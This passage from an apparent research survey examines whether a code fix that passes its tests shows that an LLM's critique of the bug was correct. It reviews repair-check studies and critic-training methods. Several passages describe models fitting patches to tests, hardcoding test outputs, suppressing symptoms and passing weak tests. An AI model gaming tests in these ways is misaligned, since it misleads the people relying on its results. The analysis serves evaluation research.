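|---|---|---|---|---|
| TigerJython, a teaching environment | 38.9% | 76.0% | 92.5% | 31.2% |
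| Codeforces, a competition site | 55.2% | 72.4% | 98.8% | 64.2% |

The check almost doubled precision on the first set, but it withheld explanations from two thirds of the students who would have received one. To see how much of this loss was unavoidable, the researchers calculated how a perfect filter that knew the experts' ratings would perform. At the same precision, it could have delivered explanations for 47.1% of the TigerJython programs and 75.0% of the Codeforces programs. A filter that simply rejected long explanations did worse than PyFiXV on both sets.

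The same research group later worked on smaller models that can run in a student's web browser. In *Hints-In-Browser*, Kotalwar, Gotovos and Singla (2024) had experts rate the hints and described a model's success at repairing programs as a good proxy for the quality of its hints. This supports a weaker conclusion than a repair check does, because it applies to the model in general and does not test any one explanation.

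### Choosing the fixer and what it sees

A stronger fixer can make the check worse. When Phung and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 as the student, precision on the basic algorithms fell from 94.7% to 84.8%, barely above the 82.0% without any check. This happened because GPT-4 often repaired the program correctly even when the explanation was wrong. For a similar reason, Ni and colleagues had smaller models use NExT's explanations.

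If an explanation has no effect, the fixer is equally likely to succeed with or without it. With ten attempts of each kind, the rule accepts such an explanation 3% of the time if the fixer succeeds on 10% of attempts, 49% if it succeeds on half, and 66% if it succeeds on 90%. If the system can try three useless explanations with the fixer that succeeds half the time, the chance of accepting at least one is 87%.

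The gain also can't exceed 1 − P(pass | code). The strongest current models can find nearly every planted fault in a short program by reading the code, so if one of them is the fixer, even an excellent critique would produce almost no gain. Researchers can use a weaker fixer or harder bugs, but a fixer that is too weak may fail to carry out a correct suggestion.

**The fixer can be allowed to reject a critique.** Phung and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to write "Explanation is bad." and stop if anything in the explanation was wrong or too confusing. This can catch a bad explanation even if the fixer could have repaired the program anyway, but the result then depends partly on how the fixer rates the explanation. The zero passes for the merging program could include both refusals and failed repairs. Only the prompt without the explanation told GPT-3.5 to make as few changes as possible, so some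 of the difference between n₁ and n₂ may be due to the instructions.

A critique that contains the whole corrected program will probably pass, whatever it says about the cause, because the fixer can copy the code. *DebugTA* (Fu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in a system that writes suggestions for students. The teaching model can see correct solutions that other students submitted, and GPT-4o-mini plays the student. If the simulated student's final program is too similar to the correct solution and too different from the faulty program, it scores zero.

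When the teaching model simply received a correct solution in its prompt, 8% to 37% of the final programs counted as copies. DebugTA instead chooses the correct solution most similar to the student's program and renames its variables to match where necessary. This reduced the share of copies to between 3% and 9%.

On 100 hard problems, GPT-4o-mini repaired 12% of the programs by itself and 42% with suggestions from a DebugTA teacher that also used GPT-4o-mini. The suggestions helped, but some of the information in them came from the correct solutions, so the difference doesn't measure the model's ability to diagnose bugs.

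Fu and colleagues also compared the simulated student, GPT-4o-mini, with two people on eight problems. After reading the suggestions, GPT-4o-mini passed an average of 46.25% of the tests, compared with 43.75% for a beginner and 71.25% for a doctoral student in computer science. Two people and eight problems are too few to show that a model responds to suggestions as a beginner would.

A critique can also contain too little information to be useful in a check. When Phung and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the one-sentence hint instead of the full explanation, coverage on the basic algorithms fell from 76.0% to 56.0% and precision fell from 94.7% to 89.3%.

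If the fixer has access to a test, it can write code for that input alone, such as a line in `mean_of_top` that returns 7.0 for `[1, 5, 9]`. GPT-3.5 had no access to the tests in either run, which prevents this unless the explanation mentions the test's input and expected output. But without the tests, an explanation could help merely by repeating the test result. A stricter comparison would give the fixer the test result in both runs, so that any gain came from the explanation. Xie and colleagues did something close to this when they compared critiques with raw test output.

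Besides checking whether a repair passes tests, we can also compare it with the smallest change that would fix the bug. Porbeck and colleagues did this for the successful repairs and found that, for some models, better explanations led to repairs closer to that smallest change. The comparison could help identify a critique that leads the fixer to change unrelated parts of the program.

### Scoring critics by the corrections they produce

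Averaging repair-check results over many problems also gives a score for the model that writes the critiques. An older method asks the critic for a verdict on each solution and checks whether the verdict is correct, but a critic can correctly say that a solution is wrong and give a bad reason. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had people read critiques from CriticBench, a benchmark that uses this older method. The readers judged 30.1% of the critiques to be low quality, but most of these, 26.0% of all critiques, came with a correct verdict.

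RealCritic instead scores the correction that follows the critique. It contains 2,093 mathematics and multiple-choice problems, not programming tasks. For each problem, the model receives another model's solution, writes a critique and gives a corrected answer. About half of the solutions are already correct, so a model that changed nothing would score about 50%. GPT-4o averaged 55.1% and OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 65.6%.

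The 50% baseline is less informative than a run without the critique. The same model writes the critique and the correction, so it could ignore the solution it was given and solve the problem afresh. Tang and colleagues adjusted the prompt and checked the outputs to reduce this. GPT-4o got 58.6% right when it solved the problems from scratch, more than it did after critiquing. Four of the six models did worse after critiquing than when solving directly. They often replaced correct answers with wrong ones, especially on specialised science questions. All six models are now old, but the same comparison would be useful for newer ones.

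For code, *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate fixer. Its benchmark, c-CRAB, is based on human comments on proposed changes to Python projects. GPT-5.2 turned each suitable comment into a test that fails on the proposed change and passes after the developers' correction. The fixer is a coding agent (Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6) that revises the code after reading a review but never sees the tests.

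This method can detect the same criticism in different words. In one case, a human reviewer pointed out that a function would crash on the input `[1]`. OpenAI's Codex review tool found the same problem but described it in almost entirely different words. The fixer used the Codex review to correct the function, and the test passed.

Zhang and colleagues kept a test only if the fixer could pass it after reading the human comment. This removed 247 of 481 comments, so about half of the comments that had led to real corrections did not lead to a passing revision, even with a capable agent as the fixer. The filter also guarantees the human score of 100%. The remaining 234 tests come from 184 proposed changes.

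| Review tool | Comments per change | Tests that run the code | Tests that inspect the code | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 38.1% | 30.7% | 32.1% |
| Devin Review | 7.3 | 31.0% | 23.4% | 24.8% |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 38.1% | 19.8% | 23.1% |
| Codex | 1.8 | 38.1% | 16.1% | 20.1% |

Only 42 of the tests run the code, and three of the four tools did equally well on them. The other 192 tests inspect the source code, for example by looking for a particular name. In one case, a human reviewer wanted to replace a text field limited to 200 characters with an unlimited one. Claude Code noticed the limit but suggested raising or documenting it. The test required the name of the unlimited field type, so the revision failed. This failure seems fair because a higher limit only postpones the problem, but a test of this kind could reject a different solution that works.

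A review can be useful and still score low on c-CRAB. Two of the researchers examined 92 comments from the four tools and judged 84% of them useful. The tools often raised valid points that the human reviewers had not mentioned, and these points don't count towards the score. The score therefore measures agreement with particular human comments more than the accuracy of a review.

Zhang and colleagues don't report how many tests the fixer would pass if it revised the code without any review. Some of the 20% to 32% may come from problems the fixer would have noticed by itself. Their comparison of the four tools is still informative because all four used the same fixer, but it can't measure how much any of the reviews helped.

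The fixer also reads all of a tool's comments together, so a passing test doesn't show which comment led to the fix. SWE-Review, another benchmark, has a similar limitation because it scores reviewers by how many issues are resolved after rounds of writing, reviewing and revising code. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) proposes tracking each criticism separately through every revision, which would show whether a problem was fully fixed, partly fixed or had returned.

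## If the fix passes, was the explanation right?

A repair check tests the code that a fixer writes, so it tests the explanation only indirectly. In a small study of ChatGPT, about 90% of the good fixes came with a correct explanation, but almost half of the correct explanations came with a bad fix. The 90% figure is probably too high for a check that relies on tests and a strong fixer, because a wrong explanation can pass such a check in several ways.

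### The four combinations in one study

In *Studying and Understanding the Effectiveness and Failures of Conversational LLM-Based Repair*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked gpt-3.5-turbo to repair 53 bugs from Defects4J and explain each bug in the same answer. In one version of the task, the model rewrote the whole faulty method. In the other, it was told which lines were faulty and replaced only those. The model did both versions three times for the 30 bugs that need a change in one place, and only the whole-method version three times for the other 23, which need changes in two or three places. This produced 249 explanations.

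The researchers asked whether each explanation identified the faulty lines, gave the reason they were wrong, and showed how they led to the failure, which correspond to the place, cause and link of a good critique. A correct explanation had to do all three. Partly correct explanations did one or two, described the test failure only in general terms, or mixed correct and false claims. A patch counted as correct if it did the same thing as the developers' patch.

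| Explanation | Correct patch | Incorrect patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 35 | 31 | 66 |
| Partly correct | 3 | 50 | 53 |
| Incorrect | 1 | 129 | 130 |
| Total | 39 | 210 | 249 |

Of the 39 correct patches, 35 came with a correct explanation. Keeping only the explanations with a correct patch would raise the share that are correct from 27% to 90%, but it would also discard 31 of the 66 correct explanations (47%).

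The paper's text gives 25 correct patches for the 66 correct explanations, but its table lists 10, 17 and 8, which add up to 35. The text may leave out the 10. The paper also reports 210 failed repairs, which leaves 39 correct patches out of 249 and fits the table. But its counts of correct patches for each version of the task do not match the table, so the figures are approximate. Using 25 instead of 35 would change the 90% to 86% and the 47% to 62%.

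The result may not carry over to an ordinary repair check. Chen, Wu and colleagues compared the patches with the developers' patches by hand, whereas a repair check only runs tests, so it would also accept wrong patches that pass them. The same model also wrote the explanation and the patch together, so both were likely to be right or wrong depending on whether it had diagnosed the bug correctly. A separate fixer can correctly diagnose a bug that the critic misdiagnosed.

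The effect of the fixer can be calculated. Let p be the share of explanations that are right, s the pass rate after a right explanation and w the pass rate after a wrong one. The share of right explanations among those that pass is

P(right | pass) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)w)

If partly correct explanations count as wrong, the ChatGPT study has p = 0.27, s = 0.53 and w = 0.02, and the formula gives the same 90%. If a stronger fixer succeeded after 80% of the right explanations and half of the wrong ones, with the same p, only 37% of the explanations that pass would be right. The check depends heavily on w, the rate at which the fixer succeeds despite a wrong explanation.

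### Wrong explanations that pass

The table shows four ways a wrong or superficial explanation can pass a repair check. The examples use `mean_of_top`, which returns 3.0 instead of 7.0, and the related crash caused by a blank line in the scores file.

| What goes wrong | Example critique | Why the tests pass |
|---|---|---|
| The fixer ignores the critique | "The slice is off by one." | The fixer notices the ascending sort by itself and corrects it. |
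| The tests are weak | "The slice starts in the wrong place. Use `[1:]`." | The change gives 7.0 for the only test. |
| The patch hides the symptom | "The sort cannot handle `None`. Skip it." | The crash stops, but the parser still produces `None`. |
| The critique contains the finished code | "The division loses precision. Use this function instead," followed by a correct version | The fixer copies the code. |

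### When the fixer ignores the critique

In *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) had InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, write feedback on faulty Python programs and then repair them. In 14% of the 50 feedback samples they read, InstructGPT wrote that the program needed no correction, although it had failed its tests, and in 8% the feedback was unrelated to the program. They report that InstructGPT's repairs were often correct even when its feedback was not, but they give no count.

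They also tested whether a smaller model, the 6.1-billion-parameter CodeGen-Mono, used the feedback it received. The test covered only problems that the model had failed to solve in 30 attempts. For each problem, people had written feedback on one faulty program. As a control, the researchers shuffled the feedback so that the model received comments on other programs.

| Feedback | Repaired in one attempt | Repaired within ten attempts |
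|---|---|---|
| For the same program | 2.0% | 13.8% |
| Shuffled | 0.4% | 4.0% |

The model clearly used the feedback, since its success rate within ten attempts fell by 71% when the feedback was shuffled. The rate was still 4.0%, so the model could repair some programs without relevant feedback. If successful repairs were used to check the feedback in this case, up to three in ten of them might provide no evidence about it.

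Unlike removing the critique, shuffling still gives the fixer a comment of similar length and style, so any difference in results comes from the content. But an irrelevant comment can mislead the fixer, which would make the real critiques look more helpful than they are.

The shuffled result is an average over a set of problems, so it cannot show which critiques the fixer ignored. To judge a single critique, researchers need repeated attempts with and without it, as in the rule Phung and colleagues used for student hints. A weak fixer is preferable for this test. Researchers could also compare the critique with several critiques of other programs.

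### When the tests are weak

In *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google*, Rondon, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran a Gemini 1.5 Pro repair agent 20 times on each of 178 bugs from Google's internal projects, and measured how often it produced plausible patches and how often it produced correct ones. They call a patch valid if it does the same thing as the developers' patch, which is close to what "correct patch" means here. The table counts the bugs for which at least one of the 20 runs produced a plausible patch, and those for which at least one produced a valid patch.

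| Source of the bug report | Bugs | Plausible patch | Correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitizers, which detect memory and threading errors | 50 | 39 (78%) | 31 (62%) |
| A tool that finds tests whose result depends on their order | 50 | 34 (68%) | 12 (24%) |
| People | 78 | 20 (25.6%) | 14 (17.9%) |

Of the test-order bugs that appeared fixed, about two thirds had no correct patch. The check reran the tests only in the order that had exposed the bug, so a patch could pass by working for that order alone. Rondon and colleagues suggest trying more orders. For bugs reported by people, they describe the gap between passing and correct patches as small, because the developers' tests were strict and the agent could not see them. But 6 of the 20 such bugs with a plausible patch had no correct one, a larger proportion than for the sanitizer bugs (8 of 39).

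In these figures, a bug counts as correctly fixed if at least one of 20 runs produced a correct patch, even if other patches for the same bug passed the tests but were wrong. The figures therefore do not give the share of passing patches that were correct.

The gap is wider in *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* by Ho, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025). They studied regression bugs, in which a change to a program breaks something that used to work. GPT-4o received the faulty method and the failing tests. In some versions, it could also revise its patch after seeing new test results, or received information about the change that caused the bug.

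| Language and method | Bugs | Plausible patch | Correct patch | Correct as a share of plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java, single prompt | 150 | 35 | 13 | 37% |
| Java, revisions after test results | 150 | 60 | 18 | 30% |
| Java, revisions and information about the change | 150 | 72 | 29 | 40% |
| Python, single prompt | 50 | 25 | 6 | 24% |
| Python, revisions after test results | 50 | 29 | 6 | 21% |
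| Python, revisions and information about the change | 50 | 35 | 10 | 29% |

The final column matters most for a repair check because it is limited to bugs with a passing patch. With revisions but no information about the change, GPT-4o correctly repaired 12% of all the Java bugs and 30% of those for which it had a plausible patch. Letting it revise produced plausible patches for 25 more Java bugs but correct patches for only five more. Ho and colleagues suggest that the model was fitting its patches to the tests. A fixer in a repair check could do the same if it were allowed to keep trying until the tests passed.

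In one of their examples, a program writes a time into a block of text. The position of the fractional seconds should be `29 - (9 - nanoSize)`, but the program has 30 instead of 29. GPT-4o used the failure message to find the right line, then replaced the whole expression with the length of the block. That is correct only when `nanoSize` is 9, as it was in the test. A critique that recommended this change would locate the bug but misstate its cause, and the fix would still pass the test.

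Neither study rated explanations, but a wrong explanation can accompany a patch that passes the tests. Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe a case in *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair*. A Java function can return a string without checking whether it is null. ThinkRepair, a repair system using CodeLlama, produced the explanation that the function should not return the string at all. This is wrong, because the caller may need the string. ThinkRepair's patch passed every test but was incorrect. A second system, ReInFix, used GPT-4o and correctly identified the missing null check.

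Tests can be too weak to exercise the fault. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) asked three models to reproduce 212 small changes to C projects, mostly bug fixes. They ran the projects' tests and also inspected every result by hand. GPT-4o's code passed the tests for 124 changes, but in the seven projects that had tests, they judged only 60 of its changes correct, so at least 64 of the 124 passing changes were wrong. In the video software FFmpeg, all 56 changes they could test passed, but only 10 of GPT-4o's 75 changes were correct.

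Chong and colleagues explain that many fixes came without a new test, so a model could leave the bug in place and still pass. A repair check avoids this problem if at least one test fails before the repair. It still needs other tests to catch changes that work for only one input.

More tests can be generated automatically if a correct patch is available. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) introduces PatchDiff, which generates tests that behave differently on a model's patch and the developers' patch. A vague bug report may allow more than one behaviour, so a difference does not prove that the model's patch is wrong. The researchers therefore also judged the suspicious patches by hand.

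When only the model's patch exists, researchers can hide some tests from both the critic and the fixer. The `[1:]` patch for `mean_of_top` would fail a hidden test on `([1, 5, 9, 10], 2)`.

### When the patch hides the symptom

A patch can make a failure disappear without correcting the fault. Such a patch would earn credit for a critique that blames the sort, where the crash appeared, instead of the parser that caused it.

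*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes this behaviour in agents that repair security flaws in C and C++ programs. When the agents received too much unfiltered information, they tended to suppress the crash instead of repairing its cause. The paper's system, Kumushi, runs the program to find code related to the cause and ranks it by the strength of the evidence. Human experts preferred Kumushi's patches to those of OpenAI's Codex by a margin of 20%, but the automated checks did not detect this difference. This shows that the experts noticed something the checks missed, although their preference does not prove that the patches are correct.

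*DebugRepair* (2026) gives an example from a charting library, in which a function turns a number into a colour. For the input −0.5, the function correctly limits the number to the allowed range and stores 0.0 in `v`. It then calculates the colour value `g` from the original number instead of `v` and gets −127, which is not legal. One patch limits `g` just before the function uses it, while the developers' patch calculates `g` from `v`.

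*DebugRepair* classifies the patch that limits `g` as plausible but incorrect. But because `g` rises in proportion to the input, limiting it at both ends would give the same colour as the developers' patch for every input, and no test of the function's output could distinguish the two. The explanations would still differ, because "the colour value is out of range" describes the symptom without giving the cause, which is that the calculation uses the original number instead of `v`.

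Recorded values can help to separate the two. In this run, `v` is 0.0 and `g` is −127, so the error must arise in the calculation of `g`. Researchers could require a critique to name the first step where a value goes wrong, then check that step against the execution trace. They could also test the code that the critique blames. For example, a test of `read_scores` on a file with a blank line would fail both before and after a patch that only changes the sort.

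### When the critique contains the finished code

A critique that gives the wrong cause can also lead to a passing fix because it includes working code for the fixer to copy. Comparing pass rates with and without the critique won't catch this, because the critique does raise the pass rate. Shuffling critiques across problems won't catch it either, because code written for another problem would fail.

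Nobody appears to have measured how often wrong critiques pass in this way. The closest evidence is the simulated student's copying in the study by Fu and colleagues.

One remedy is to remove code from the critique before the fixer reads it. This could remove useful information, since `reverse=True` is the clearest description of the change that `mean_of_top` needs. A looser rule would allow short expressions but not whole lines or functions.

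Another remedy is to score the parts of the critique separately, as Yoshida and colleagues did for explanations of quantum programs. The critique that blames precision would then be marked right about the change but wrong about the cause. Their raters also checked whether each explanation mentioned every place the patch modified. This check would catch a critique that explains only one of the three edits its code makes.

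### Questioning the model about altered programs

These remedies all depend on tests, traces or human raters. Nguyen Tung and colleagues' method, MetaReJ, instead looks for contradictions in a model's answers.

1. MetaReJ rewrites the faulty program in ten ways. Five versions keep the bug, and five have a different bug.
2. It shows the model its original patch and asks how to fix each new version.
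3. It asks the same model whether each of these new explanations also applies to the original program.
4. The answer should be yes for the five versions with the same bug and no for the others. If more than half of the answers are wrong, MetaReJ rejects the original explanation. An answer of "not sure" counts as half wrong.

One rewritten version of the function with the missing null check had the same bug but arranged its `if` statements differently. ThinkRepair explained how to fix this version, then rejected the same explanation for the original function. It also accepted an explanation of a different bug. ReInFix judged both explanations correctly.

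To test the method, annotators used the developers' patches, the bug reports and the failing tests to label 1,756 explanations from three repair systems. They judged 69.3% of them incorrect. The rate was 57.1% for ReInFix and higher for the two systems that used CodeLlama, an older and weaker model. None of these rates applies to the leading models of late 2026.

Depending on the system, MetaReJ rejected between 50% and 72% of the incorrect explanations, and between 88% and 96% of the explanations it rejected were incorrect. These figures suit a tool that warns programmers about bad explanations, but someone collecting critique labels needs to know how many of the accepted explanations are correct. For ReInFix, MetaReJ accepted 91% of the correct explanations and half of the incorrect ones, so about 58% of the accepted explanations were correct, up from 43% before the check. For ThinkRepair,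 the share rose from 13% to about 28%.

A model's explanations can also be consistent but wrong. In one case, a function failed because it did not check whether a list of characters was empty. ThinkRepair attributed the failure to a condition that used "and" instead of "or". It gave the same explanation for an equivalent version of the program and classified this explanation as applying to the original too, so MetaReJ found no contradiction.

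Replacing the model in step 3 with Claude Opus 4.5 did not improve the overall results. The change led to more false accusations, perhaps because the method works by exposing contradictions within a single model's reasoning. MetaReJ could still be useful alongside a repair check, since it can catch a wrong explanation even when the patch passes.

### Right explanations that fail

A repair check also rejects correct explanations, and the simplest reason is that the model writing the repair is weak. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues checked by hand that their human feedback was correct, but CodeGen repaired only 2.0% of the programs in one attempt before it was trained to use feedback. After training on 44 examples of feedback and repairs, it repaired 19% of a separate set of 128 programs in one attempt and 47% within ten. For 39% of those programs, it failed in all 30 attempts. A single-attempt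 repair check using the trained model would have rejected about four in five correct critiques.

Chong and colleagues give an example with a stronger model, GPT-4o. A function in a C library removed an item from a list but returned the wrong one. The developers fixed it by replacing `index` with `p` on one line, and wrote in their description of the fix that the correct item was at index `p`. GPT-4o received this description and the whole file, but it changed the calculation of `p` and used a field that did not exist, so the code did not compile.

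Other failures are mechanical. In the study by Chen, Wu and colleagues, 58.9% of ChatGPT's patches for the 30 single-place bugs did not compile when it had to replace only the faulty lines. Most of these patches repeated lines from the surrounding code or changed the wrong place. When ChatGPT rewrote the whole method, 11.1% did not compile. Researchers can therefore get working fixes from some correct explanations by giving the fixer an easier format or letting it correct compilation errors before the tests run.

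#### Several faults

A critique can correctly explain one fault in a program that has another. A critique that attributes the crash to the parser is right, but after the fixer corrects the parser, a test that expects 7.0 will still fail because the program sorts in ascending order.

Even if the critique covers every fault, the fixer may repair only some of them. In the experiment by Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, the trained model succeeded less often when the feedback addressed more bugs. A single fault can also require changes in several places. In the study by Chong and colleagues, one memory leak had to be fixed on two paths through a function, and GPT-4o fixed it on only one. The inspectors classed 14 of GPT-4o's 212 changes as partial fixes of this kind.

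Researchers could give the fixer one point of a critique at a time, as Chen, Scheurer and colleagues suggest. They could also credit a critique if the original failure disappears and a different one replaces it. The critique of the parser would then get credit, but so would a critique that led to a patch that only hides the crash, so researchers would still need to check the cause.

In the ChatGPT study, correct explanations led to correct patches about as often for bugs with several faulty locations (8 of 16) as for bugs with only one (27 of 50). These numbers are too small to settle whether having several faulty locations makes a difference.

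#### Missing context

The fixer may also lack information it needs to carry out a good suggestion. Chen, Wu and colleagues gave ChatGPT only the faulty method and the test failure. Across all their experiments, it repaired 5 of 5 bugs that needed only basic elements of the language, 6 of 10 that needed code from the same method, and 17 of 38 that needed code from elsewhere. The difference between the last two rates, 60% and 45%, is small given that one group has only ten bugs.

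In a more difficult case from Ho and colleagues, a task-scheduling library began rejecting time ranges that wrap around, such as from second 20 to second 10 of the next minute, after a developer added a strict check to five fields. The correct fix removes the check from all of them except the year. Neither the faulty method nor the failing test shows that the year is an exception.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o usually blamed an off-by-one error and changed limits that were correct. A few patches removed the strict check but failed because they also changed the limits. A repair check would have rejected even the correct part of this diagnosis. The missing information was in the code's history, and giving GPT-4o this history raised its correct repairs across all the Java bugs from 18 to 29.

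#### A flaw that no test exercises

Some true critiques cannot change a test result. If a fixer follows the critique about short lists in `mean_of_top`, the code will still fail the test in which it returns 3.0. If the sort has already been repaired, every existing test passes with or without the short-list correction, so the critique appears to have no value in either case.

The critic could support such a claim with a new test, such as one checking that `mean_of_top([8], 2)` returns 8.0. The test should fail on the current code and pass after the suggested change. Zhang and colleagues similarly turned reviewers' comments into tests. But the expected result must come from the requirements or from a person, because a critic that invents a requirement can also write a test for it.

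### Does the stated cause have to be true?

One could argue that the stated cause matters little if the critique helps. People often find a bug by following a mistaken idea, and the Reflexion agent that drew the wrong lesson about the desk lamp still succeeded on its next attempt. Usefulness is also easier to measure than truth, and the two often go together. In Porbeck and colleagues' experiments, for example, repairs succeeded more often with higher-scoring explanations.

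This argument is strongest when only the repaired code is kept for training. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues used human feedback to produce 78 repaired programs, then trained CodeGen on the programs without the feedback. Its success rate on new problems rose from 26% to 36%. If some of the feedback had identified the wrong cause but still led to a correct program, the mistake would not have entered the final training data.

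A critique's usefulness can depend on which fixer reads it. One fixer may ignore the false claim that the slice in `mean_of_top` is off by one, while another may believe it and change the slice. If a critique only has to raise the pass rate, it can stop being useful when developers replace the fixer, whereas a correct account of the ascending sort stays correct for any reader.

When a critique is used as a training label, the critic learns to make its false claim about the slice, even if the fixer ignored that claim and repaired the sort. A programmer who believes the critic may then check other slices for the same supposed error and overlook other ascending sorts.

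Nguyen Tung and colleagues point out that people also use explanations to decide whether to accept a patch, and they argue that incorrect explanations are a sign of unreliable repairs. For the function with the missing null check, the wrong explanation gave a careful reader a reason to distrust a patch that had passed every test. In the ChatGPT study, only 1 of 130 incorrect explanations came with a correct patch, which supports the argument for that model. The sign becomes less reliable if a strong fixer can produce a correct patch despite a bad explanation, because a programmer might then reject the patch for its explanation.

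Cai and colleagues found that some repairs passed even though the model had misunderstood the bug, and that the model did not always repair bugs it had understood. Developers who want labels therefore need to check the stated cause as well as the suggested change, for example by comparing that cause with the execution trace and the requirements. They also need to check that the stated cause produced the failure, because a critique such as the one about short lists can describe a real flaw and still be the wrong label.

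## What does a critic learn from these explanations?

After training, a critic often has to judge code without running it, because much code has no tests. Developers can still use tests to train it. They can reward the critic when its verdict matches the test result, whatever reasons it gives. They can train the critic to imitate critiques written by a model that knows the test result. Or they can give each critique to a fixer and reward the critic if the revised code passes the tests.

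The same mistake has different effects under these signals. Suppose a critic claims that the slice in `mean_of_top` is off by one, when the real fault is the ascending sort.

| Training signal | What happens to the off-by-one critique |
|---|---|
| Verdict | It earns the full reward, because it correctly calls the function wrong. |
| Imitation | The critic learns to write it if the model that wrote the labels made this mistake. |
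| Revised code | It earns nothing if the fixer changes the slice, and the full reward if the fixer ignores it and corrects the sort. |

None of these signals measures whether the stated cause is correct. Human ratings, which OpenAI used for CriticGPT, can measure this but cost far more.

### Rewarding only the verdict

Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (*Critique-Coder*, 2025) used the verdict to train models to write better programs. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and learns to favour those that earn a reward. In 80% of the tasks, the model wrote a program, and its reward was the share of tests the program passed. In the other 20%, it read another model's program, wrote a critique and ended with "True" or "False". The reward was 1 if this verdict matched the label and 0 if it didn't.

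The label was "True" if the program passed more than 80% of its tests. Ruan and colleagues chose this threshold because correct programs can time out on slow tests. But a function that fails only on an empty list could pass more than 80% of its tests, and a critic that identified the fault would receive no reward.

Adding critique tasks to the programming tasks used in training helped the 4-billion-parameter model write code. Its average score on five coding measures was 44.8 before training, 45.7 after training on programming tasks alone, 44.5 after training on critique tasks alone, and 47.2 after training on the mixture. The largest gain was on LiveCodeBench, but the researchers also used that benchmark to choose the best version of the model, so the gain may be somewhat overstated.

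Training did not make the model a useful judge of its own finished programs. Ruan and colleagues had it write ten programs for each LiveCodeBench problem and critique each program 64 times. Choosing the program with the most "True" verdicts brought no improvement. Judging its own work may be harder for a model than judging another model's, but the result gives little reason to expect accurate explanations from this kind of training.

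In *SWE-CRITIX*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a critic using both imitation and the verdict reward. The critic has 30 billion parameters and reads the record of a coding agent's work on a software issue. GPT-5.5 first compared pairs of runs on the same issue, one successful and one failed, and explained what had made the difference. Hu and Chong trained the critic to imitate 10,390 of these explanations, each rewritten to discuss only one run. They then trained it on about 109,000 other runs, with a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

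| Stage | Accuracy | Successful runs recognised | Failed runs recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57% | 85% | 0.3% |
| After imitation | 66% | 67% | 62% |
| After the verdict reward | 78% | 85% | 64% |

About 66% of the test runs succeeded, so a critic that approved every run would have been 66% accurate. Imitation therefore taught the critic to notice failures but also made it reject many good runs, and only the verdict reward raised its accuracy above that baseline. On R2E-Gym, one of the three sources of test runs, the final critic scored 62%, below the 68% it would have scored by approving every run. Hu and Chong leave to future work whether the critic's explanations are coherent and grounded in evidence.

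### How CTRL turns test results into critiques

The most complete example of the other two signals is CTRL, Xie and colleagues' method for training a critic for competitive programming. The critic and the fixer both start as Qwen2.5-Coder, but training changes only the critic. After training, the critic receives the problem and a program but no test results.

1. Qwen writes a program for each training problem, and the computer runs the tests.
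2. A template turns the result into a hint.
3. Qwen reads the problem, the program and the hint, and writes a critique. The prompt tells it not to mention the hint or give a direct solution.
4. The researchers discard critiques that refer to the hint. They then remove the hints from the input and fine-tune the critic on the remaining critiques, so that it learns to write them from the problem and the program alone.
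5. The fine-tuned critic writes eight critiques of a program without a hint, and the fixer revises the program once for each.
6. The computer tests the revisions. Training then makes the critiques that led to passing code more likely and the others less likely.

The hints in step 2 vary in how much they reveal.

| Test result | Hint |
|---|---|
| Every test passes | The program is correct, so brief positive feedback is best. |
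| Every test fails | The program is entirely wrong, so the critique should ask for a fresh start. |
| Some tests pass | A failing input, with the expected and actual outputs |
| The program crashes | The code and the error it raised |

Only the last two kinds of hint contain evidence about the fault. If a program fails every test, the hint Qwen receives is only that the program is entirely wrong. Xie and colleagues do not describe checking in steps 3 and 4 whether a critique leads to a working repair. NExT's filter-and-retrain loop, by contrast, discarded any explanation whose repair failed.

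Steps 5 and 6 maximise this quantity:

J(θ) = E[R(y)]

Here θ stands for the critic's parameters, y is the revised program, and R(y) is 1 if y passes every test and 0 otherwise. E is the average over problems, first programs, critiques and revisions. J is therefore the fixer's pass rate after it receives a critique from the critic.

To allow for programs that are easy to repair, the training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each critique with the others written about the same program. Each critique receives an advantage:

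A = (R − μ) / σ

where R is the critique's own reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group of eight. If two of the eight critiques lead to passing code, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43. The two successful critiques then have an advantage of about +1.7, and the other six about −0.6. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the critic learns nothing from that program. The method also limits the size of each update and penalises the critic for drifting too far from a reference version.

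This comparison corrects for easy programs but not for luck, because each critique leads to only one revision. It also gives the whole critique a single score. If a critique contains a false diagnosis and a useful suggestion, a successful revision reinforces both. Xie and colleagues first tried using a second network to predict each critique's reward, but its predictions were unstable. They suggest that a critique's quality depends on several aspects together, which makes it hard to tell which part led to the reward.

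### Why fine-tuning improved verdicts more than repairs

The table shows the results on CodeContests. "Repaired" and "broken" are shares of all programs.

| What the fixer reads | Test results used for feedback | Pass@1 | Repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first attempt) | No | 7.88% | – | – |
| Raw execution output | Yes | 8.97% | 2.42% | 1.33% |
| Untrained critic's account of that output | Yes | 11.76% | 3.88% | 0% |
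| Untrained critic | No | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| Critic after fine-tuning | No | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| Critic after reinforcement learning | No | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |

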